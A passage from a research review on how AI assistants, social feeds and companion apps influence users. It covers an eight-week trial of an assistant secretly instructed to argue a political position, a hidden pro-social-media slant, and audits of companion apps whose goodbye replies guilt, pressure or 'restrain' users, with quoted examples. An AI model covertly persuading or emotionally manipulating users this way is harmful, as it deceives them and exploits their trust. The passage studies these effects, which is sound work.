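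A smaller study of sleep advice, *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), had a result in the same direction. Participants followed a median of 47.9% of the recommendations from a chatbot called HealthGuru and 36.7% of those from a simpler one. HealthGuru tailored its suggestions to things like the weather and nearby parks, but it also used techniques from research on behaviour change, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed.

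Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice, with rates above 60% throughout. They take this as a sign that users don't adjust their trust to the possible consequences. Not adjusting it would be a mistake only if the advice were poor, and in this trial it rarely was. A second model screened every reply. The researchers judged that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages might have contained harmful advice, and the screening stopped those from reaching anyone. The trial therefore can't show how people would respond to bad advice about something serious.

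### Whether the advice helped

People who sought advice on a problem did not have higher well-being afterwards than people who discussed a hobby. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). At that follow-up, participants whose chatbot had personal information about them scored slightly higher than those whose chatbot had none, but no higher than the hobby group.

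People who followed the advice did improve more than people who ignored it. This was equally true of advice about hobbies, which suggests that people who were ready to make a change were more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. A single 20-minute conversation is also a small intervention compared with everything else that happens in three weeks. And because everybody talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't compare advice from a chatbot with having no conversation.

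### Eight weeks of covert argument

Unlike these assistants, the one Velez and colleagues built had a hidden aim. They tested it on people who were using it for their own purposes. It had web search, file uploads and a voice mode. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants who already used another assistant could bring over a document describing their preferences.

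Participants first used the assistant for four weeks, completing paid tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

- In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
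- In the control group (1,106 people), the assistant had no such instruction.
- In the open-persuasion group (632 people), the assistant also had no such instruction, but the final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the person's view.

The secret instruction let the assistant raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or automation. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, because the issue comes up naturally in talk about money and work and few Americans hold fixed views on it.

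Velez and colleagues combined three survey questions into a measure of support. Their main result is an intent-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to the covert assistant with everyone assigned to the ordinary one.

| Comparison | Movement towards the side argued | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the covert assistant | 0.034 SD | about 0 to 0.069 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 |

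The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert assistant. When the effects are expressed as a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved an estimated 21% of people to the side it argued for, while the covert assistant moved 1% (95% CI −1.6 to 3.7).

The smaller effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had registered in advance and which looks only for movement in the intended direction. The two-sided confidence interval just reaches zero, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. The seven weekly surveys during the trial showed no detectable difference between the groups.

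### Correcting for people who never heard the argument

The covert assistant had few chances to argue its position on basic income. People in that group had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. After five weeks, the topic had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which gave the covert assistant more openings. All three groups received these changes, so they did not bias the comparison. By the end, basic income had still never come up for 40% of the covert group.

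An intent-to-treat effect averages over these people, so it understates what the argument did to those who heard it. If the people who never heard it were unaffected, then

average effect of assignment = share who heard the argument × effect on those who heard it.

Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 0.14.

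This correction assumes that the secret instruction could change views only through those conversations. Some mentions of basic income were too hedged to count as arguing the assigned side, and if those also moved people, 0.07 is slightly too high. The correction also assumes that the instruction made nobody less likely to hear the argument, which seems safe.

Low delivery explains only part of the gap. If it explained all of it, a covert argument would have been as effective as the open conversation for anyone who heard it, and the average effect would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36). The actual average was less than a fifth of that.

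### Why hearing it still had little effect

A passing remark is a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to the subject. In a typical conversation where the covert assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. This fits the *Levers* experiments, in which persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims.

Timing may also matter, because the survey measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it ended, but weeks could pass between a covert argument and the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening to argue for basic income in the 24 hours before they finished the survey. In that subset, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 after correcting for delivery. For openings within the previous seven days, the corrected figure was 0.087. This pattern is consistent with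 an effect that fades quickly, but the respondents in the 24-hour subset weren't a random selection, since they had chosen to talk about money or work that day.

The measured effect of the open conversation may also be too large. People in that group answered the same three questions immediately before and after a chatbot argued with them, and they knew what it was trying to do. Some may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to.

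More exposure did not visibly increase the covert effect. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion they would provide. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views moved no further. The estimate cannot rule out a modest benefit from repetition, because its margin of error is about as large as the average effect.

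Weak models can't be the reason, because the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued openly in a separate experiment with 1,000 people.

### A covert slant on a topic people were paid to discuss

In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers gave half the assistants a hidden instruction, for about a week, to present social media as good for mental health, and the other half an instruction to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so that the topic would come up.

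Compared with a balanced account, views in the first group moved 0.17 SD towards the favourable position (95% CI 0.10 to 0.24), so the effect comes from the slant rather than from discussing the subject. It is five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, but half that of the open conversation.

The instruction worked largely by omission, since it told the assistant not to volunteer any harms or risks. People's answers changed mostly on two questions about harm. They became less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people, and less likely to agree that scientists consider it harmful. They became only slightly more likely to say social media does more good than harm, and no more likely to say it helps people stay connected.

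The overall effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 and no longer detectable. The effect lasted longest on the belief about scientists, which stayed about 0.1 SD lower for eight weeks. Velez and colleagues did not preregister this experiment, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

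### What the users noticed

Users of the covert assistant were more likely than the control group to say that their assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it (0.11 SD each). All these differences are larger than the small shift in their views (0.034 SD).

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers. The evidence is only suggestive, because the users did not leave. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the assistant about as much. But participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary users wouldn't have. The differences were also small, about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, so most users probably noticed little.

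### From experiments to ordinary use

The trial measures a gap that several writers have noted between what AI systems achieve in controlled conversations and in ordinary use. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against professional canvassers and world championship debaters in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm. Their main advantage was the amount of information they could produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length.

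Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning AI's persuasive ability into influence over real events may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. One reason, based on the eight-week trial, is that users seldom raise politics, and an assistant that keeps raising it makes its intent obvious. But a lack of visible evidence is weak reassurance about covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues needed 2,566 survey responses and a control group to detect an effect of 0.034 SD, which an outside observer would not have noticed. They note that an effect of that size could still matter in a close election.

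The researchers' estimate could be too high or too low for real assistants. They helped the covert assistant by picking an issue on which opinions are easy to move, paying people to keep talking and adding prompts about the economy. The effect would probably be smaller on a subject such as abortion, where views are firmer and the assistant would have fewer chances to bring the subject up.

Other features of the trial also limited the assistant's influence. The researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade or give it slanted search results. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and the researchers had warned them in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. The instruction also covered only one policy. A company could slant answers on many subjects in the same political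 direction, although Velez and colleagues point out that this would give auditors more chances to detect it.

The trial did not vary memory, so it can't show whether an assistant's passing remarks would be more persuasive if it remembered years of conversations with a user. Participants who trusted the assistant before the covert phase moved slightly more than those who did not (0.060 versus 0.021 SD), but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial also did not measure how long the covert effect lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

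An assistant has far fewer openings for unrequested political argument than for influencing what people buy. Someone who asks which novel to take on holiday has already raised the subject, so the bookshop chatbot could promote a sponsored title to every customer, and it moved about a third of them to one. Running that shop for eight weeks, with customers spending their own money, would show whether they learned to give the chatbot's advice less weight or went elsewhere.

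## Field experiments and audits of recommendation feeds

To study an assistant over eight weeks, Velez and colleagues had to build one and pay people to use it. Researchers who study feeds can often work with the real product, on accounts people already have. They mainly use three designs:

- They change the feed of randomly chosen users, for example by moving some of them from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts they follow.
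- They ask volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepts posts on their way to the screen and reorders them. This doesn't require the platform's cooperation.
- They set up automated accounts that watch a chosen series of videos, then record what the platform recommends next.

An automated account has no opinions or tastes, so it can reveal what a platform offers but not how the offer affects anyone.

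### Ratings that pull other ratings

Some of the earliest experiments tested the effect of the rating displayed with a recommendation. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. The new ratings closely matched the old ones when the system showed no prediction, according to the summary in *Understanding the implications of recommender systems*, but moved towards the prediction when it showed one.

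These people were recalling films, so the prediction may have filled gaps in their memory. Follow-up experiments, including *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, studied the effect as a form of anchoring, in which a number pulls a later judgement towards it. They still found an effect when ratings were shown at the point of consumption, when people had nothing to recall. Adomavicius and colleagues later found that randomly assigned ratings changed how much people were willing to pay for songs.

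Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system predicts that a reader will give a thriller four stars, and seeing the prediction moves her rating from three stars to three and a half. The system's measured error falls from one star to half a star, and the rating it influenced is then used to train it.

### Switching the algorithm off

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. According to Tech Policy Press' *We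 know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, Meta has cited the study as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group didn't have Facebook's usual feed. Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. In a separate Facebook dataset, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time.

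The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content but doesn't clearly overturn it. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the share would still have been about 22% lower without them (1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.76). This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the period.

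Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a comparison with a different ranking system might give different results. With that caveat, the experiment can be defended as a test of the feed people had in late 2020. But if the emergency changes made that feed milder than usual, the experiment was less likely to detect any effect of the usual algorithm on attitudes.

Broad survey questions may miss real effects too. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on well-being. The study recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead, since these might add up over time.

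### Switching it on

Most Facebook users in 2020 had already used an algorithmic feed for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could also test the switch from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, because X lets users choose between the two. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

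The table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. A dagger (†) marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD† | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD† | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 SD† | 0.00 SD |
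| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD† | +0.01 SD |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 SD† | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable from about 20% to 25%, but switching it off did not move attitudes back. For the combined measure of attitudes, the reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which rules out a reversal close to 0.12 SD.

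Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain much of this asymmetry. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative political activists, whose posts would still appear in their chronological feed if they later switched the algorithm off.

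The algorithmic feed is X's default, so the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it and may have reacted differently for that reason. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute. The direction of the effect is also specific to X in 2023, and another platform's algorithm might favour the other side or neither.

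These results make the 2020 finding less reassuring. Removing the algorithm for three months did not detectably change political attitudes, but the experiment could not determine whether years of using the algorithm had already changed them.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can use a browser extension to change one kind of content in a feed instead of the whole ranking system. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in summer 2024. *Science* published the study the following year. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made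 up about 11% of the average feed.

After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants had these posts pushed down for a week, while others got extra ones that matched their politics. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Participants, including controls | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth (95% CI) |
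|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | −91% | +2.11 points (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Hostile posts added | 529 | +23% | −2.48 points (−4.79 to −0.17) |

In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling about 5 points less angry when they saw fewer hostile posts and 5 points angrier when they saw more. The survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. Neither reducing nor increasing hostile posts significantly affected time spent, reposts or likes.

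About 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The figure includes the control groups, whose feeds weren't reordered, but it suggests that people seldom recognise a change in ranking. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between US parties, but it is only about 2 points out of 100, and the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts.

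In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects appear over a longer period. Their browser extension changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, replaced some political posts or added news from reliable sources.

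On average, the alternatives reduced a measure of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The largest individual effects were 0.044 SD for adding news and 0.042 SD for promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones.

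The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on only three, so the small change in hostility would be weak evidence on its own. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes it more convincing.

The changes had mixed effects on the other two significant outcomes. Reports of positive experiences fell by 0.038 SD, and the added news lowered them most. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's usual ranking therefore did not keep these people on the site longest, even though platforms rely heavily on engagement to rank posts.

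### What a feed suggests about other people

A feed can also change a user's idea of what others think. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 US users to a feed that maximised engagement, a chronological feed or one that limited the influence of the most extreme users.

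The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more after it. People with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. After the election, people whose feed limited extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

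### Manipulated recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested recommendations on a website designed to look like YouTube. This let them control every list of suggestions, but it meant they were studying an imitation of the platform. Their four experiments included 8,883 people and covered gun control and the minimum wage.

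In three of the experiments, people watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four real YouTube videos. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted system raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 points among conservatives. Random clicking would have raised it by about 12 points, because the slanted lists contained more of those videos. The system could therefore steer viewing by changing which videos were available, without increasing anyone's preference for one side.

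Changing the video recommendations had little effect on opinions. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in one minimum-wage experiment, where opinions moved in a conservative direction by 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The fourth experiment showed people fixed sequences of increasingly extreme videos, and the researchers again found no substantial polarising effect.

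The opening video did change some moderates' opinions, so their views were not too firm to move. The experiments are evidence against the idea that half an hour of slanted recommendations radicalises most viewers, but they can't rule out effects over months or among a small, vulnerable group.

### Automated accounts with real people's histories

Audits with automated accounts can test YouTube itself, but many lack a useful comparison. If an account follows every recommendation and ends up watching partisan videos, the researchers don't know what a person with the same history would have watched without the recommendations.

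Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to make that comparison. They selected 125 viewing histories from a large panel of US internet users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had seen, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always choosing the top recommendation beside the current video.

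On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person's viewing, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos, but lasted longer on the home page.

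The researchers conclude that users' preferences mostly determine what they watch. The design supports a narrower conclusion, because a person's real history includes the influence of recommendations: she may have found some of those 60 videos through YouTube's suggestions, and earlier suggestions may have shaped her taste, as in the formal models of preference change. The audit does show that after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, passively following its recommendations generally led to less partisan viewing than these people's actual choices.

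### What people click and what they say they want

The audit infers preferences from what people watched, which may differ from what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared stated preferences with behaviour on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

In February 2023, researchers used an extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 US users. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, so they did not see them as two separate feeds. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one.

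| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like these | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see political tweets like these | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet these users only slightly preferred its selection overall, and they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Measuring only time spent would not have revealed these preferences.

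Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by choosing the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly 20 available. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

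Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer. The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had selected for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil posts from their opponents. The ratings also came from a single point in time, so they don't show what people would want after weeks with a different feed.

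### What carries over to chatbots

The X experiment suggests that deleting an assistant's memory may not undo its earlier influence on a user's choices. A stored note that a reader enjoys crime fiction may lead her to buy the first book in a thriller series, and she may still buy the second after researchers delete the note. Comparing her with someone whose note remains would therefore understate the memory's influence. Randomly giving new users an assistant with or without memory would come closer to measuring its full effect.

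The YouTube experiments also suggest that an assistant can steer users' choices just by which items it suggests. If three of its four suggestions are thrillers, more people will probably choose a thriller, even if the descriptions are neutral. The effect could be stronger than on a feed, where users can scroll past the first few items. In the bookshop experiment, however, sponsored placement had little effect when all the books came from the same search.

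Other results are harder to apply to assistants, which write their own text instead of selecting other people's. A browser extension can move a hostile post in a feed without altering it, which isolates the effect of ranking. But instructing an assistant to promote a thriller may change which books it includes, how it describes them and which drawbacks it mentions, all at once.

Readers also get different clues from feeds and assistants about where the words came from. A post on X usually appears under its author's name, so a reader who distrusts the author can discount it. An assistant may combine a publisher's blurb, a critic's review and its own inference about the reader's taste in one paragraph, all in the same tone.

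The amount of exposure also differs. Participants in the hostile-posts experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day, whereas the covert assistant seldom had a chance to discuss basic income. A feed can influence people through many brief, unrequested exposures, while an assistant is often answering someone who is about to make a choice. Effect sizes from feeds are therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant would change that choice.

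## Audits and experiments on companion apps

A company that runs a companion app earns more when its users keep talking, so the choices at stake are mostly about the relationship: whether to stay, what to disclose and whether to pay. Suppose a user chats to a companion every evening and types that she is going to bed. She closes the app if the companion replies "Sleep well", but may stay another ten minutes if it says it was just about to tell her something.

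Some people say goodbye to chatbots out of social habit. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. A goodbye signals to the software that the user is about to leave, and manners make its reply awkward to ignore. Users can also form strong bonds with their companions. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites earlier research by De Freitas in which about half of the users of Replika, a popular companion app, had a romantic relationship with their companion.

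### What six apps replied to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes, such as "I think I'll log off now", to each of six companion apps after four exchanges of small talk. Two of the researchers then checked the replies for emotional manipulation and sorted what they found into six tactics. The shares below add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
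|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | Offering to show a selfie taken that day | 16% |
| Restraining the user in words | "No, you're not going", after grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
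| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. None appeared in replies from Flourish, which the researchers included as a contrast because its maker, a public benefit corporation, designed it for mental health. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the share across all six apps is 31%.

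The abstract describes the messages as "1,200 real farewells", but according to the method section, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation and the researchers took the goodbyes from a prepared list. The apps' replies were genuine, so the audit shows what these products sent to a new user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. It doesn't show how often actual users get such replies, since they may have talked to the same companion for a year, and many leave without saying goodbye.

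The audit also can't show who is responsible for the behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. A possessive reply might come from a user's description of a jealous boyfriend rather than the company's instructions. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, prompts or something else produces the behaviour. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, but one app isn't enough to establish that its business model is the reason.

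### What people did after the reply

The researchers then ran three experiments with US adults. (The abstract gives the total as 3,300, although the final samples add up to 3,458.) In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4, then sent a goodbye as instructed. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and people could stop there or continue for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short written exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

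All five tactics significantly increased both messages and time. In the last column, a dagger (†) marks a significant difference from the neutral reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Hinting at something missed | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
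| Restraining the user in words | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8† |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2† |
| Suggesting that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Implying that leaving hurts | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0† |

The paper's best-known finding is that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is based on the number of messages people sent after the hint, which rose by 3.37. The increase is between 14 and 15 times the neutral group's average of 0.23, a large multiple because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The same hint kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer.

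The wording of the neutral farewell probably added to the difference, because it wished people a calm and peaceful day, which needs no answer. The hint was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and the companion couldn't say it until the person wrote back. An innocent question, such as whether the person had plans for the evening, might also have drawn a few messages. No group received one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving the conversation open. The researchers also decided when participants said goodbye, so the participants hadn't chosen to leave.

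People who stayed did not report expecting more enjoyment. In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment hardly changed. The hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The other tactics were linked to anger. Angrier people sent more messages but did not stay longer, because they wrote brief protests. The researchers did not assign the emotions at random, so the evidence that curiosity and anger caused people to stay is weaker than the evidence that the replies did.

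Guilt did not explain the effect, but politeness may have contributed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. One person, after the companion "grabbed" their arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening. Much of the engagement the experiment measured was therefore people trying to leave without being rude. Guilt might matter more to someone who has known a companion for months than to someone who met it 15 minutes earlier.

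The harsher tactics (restraint, claims of hurt and pressure for an answer) all made people more inclined to leave the app and criticise it to others. Restraint and claims of hurt also made people more likely to think that the company deserved to be sued. But the hint, which kept people longest, produced no significant backlash on any measure, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore have no reason to remove it. Real users might react differently, since these participants were judging an app they had never used.

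### Paying, disclosing and trying to cancel

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited whole apps. In November 2025, they worked through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as a new user, before and after paying, and recorded 276 dark patterns. Many were familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining. Others used the relationship:

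- Paradot announced that the companion was forming memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the user clicked to see them.
- Replika displayed a "diary" by the companion, with some entries that seemed to encourage the user to disclose more.
- Linky, Paradot and Replika gave the relationship a level, which rose with certain actions and unlocked features such as greater intimacy.

The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked why, and HiWaifu's described itself walking away. Each app received only one such message, so the results don't show how often it would reply this way.

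The total of 276 also depends on judgement. The annotators disagreed on 12% of the 89 patterns that fitted none of the established categories, often over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulative. The audit recorded which patterns the apps contained but did not test whether those patterns made anyone pay or disclose more.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared chat excerpts. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for the relationship to progress. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the interviews show that this behaviour occurs, but not how common it is.

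### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues used five versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B that accompanied joking, expressing feelings and showing personal interest in the user, then added or subtracted different amounts of it to make each version. The scale ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely personal). The table compares the versions above zero with those below it.

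| Rating, out of 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |

The intention to seek companionship matters most for steering because it concerns a later choice. In a parallel trial, this intention did not change significantly among people who had only one conversation and answered the same question a month later.

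Attachment and appeal peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants, so these results are relevant to ordinary chatbots as well as companion apps.

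Sadness at parting grew over the month even as people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found the pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person would develop it. That estimate deserves caution because it comes from a one-sided test, and because most of the rise in sadness occurred in the final week, when people may have been sad about losing the chatbot without being dependent on it.

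At the end of the trial, the researchers also observed whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest for the moderately relationship-seeking version, but on average it did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and colder versions.

### Whether staying longer is harmful

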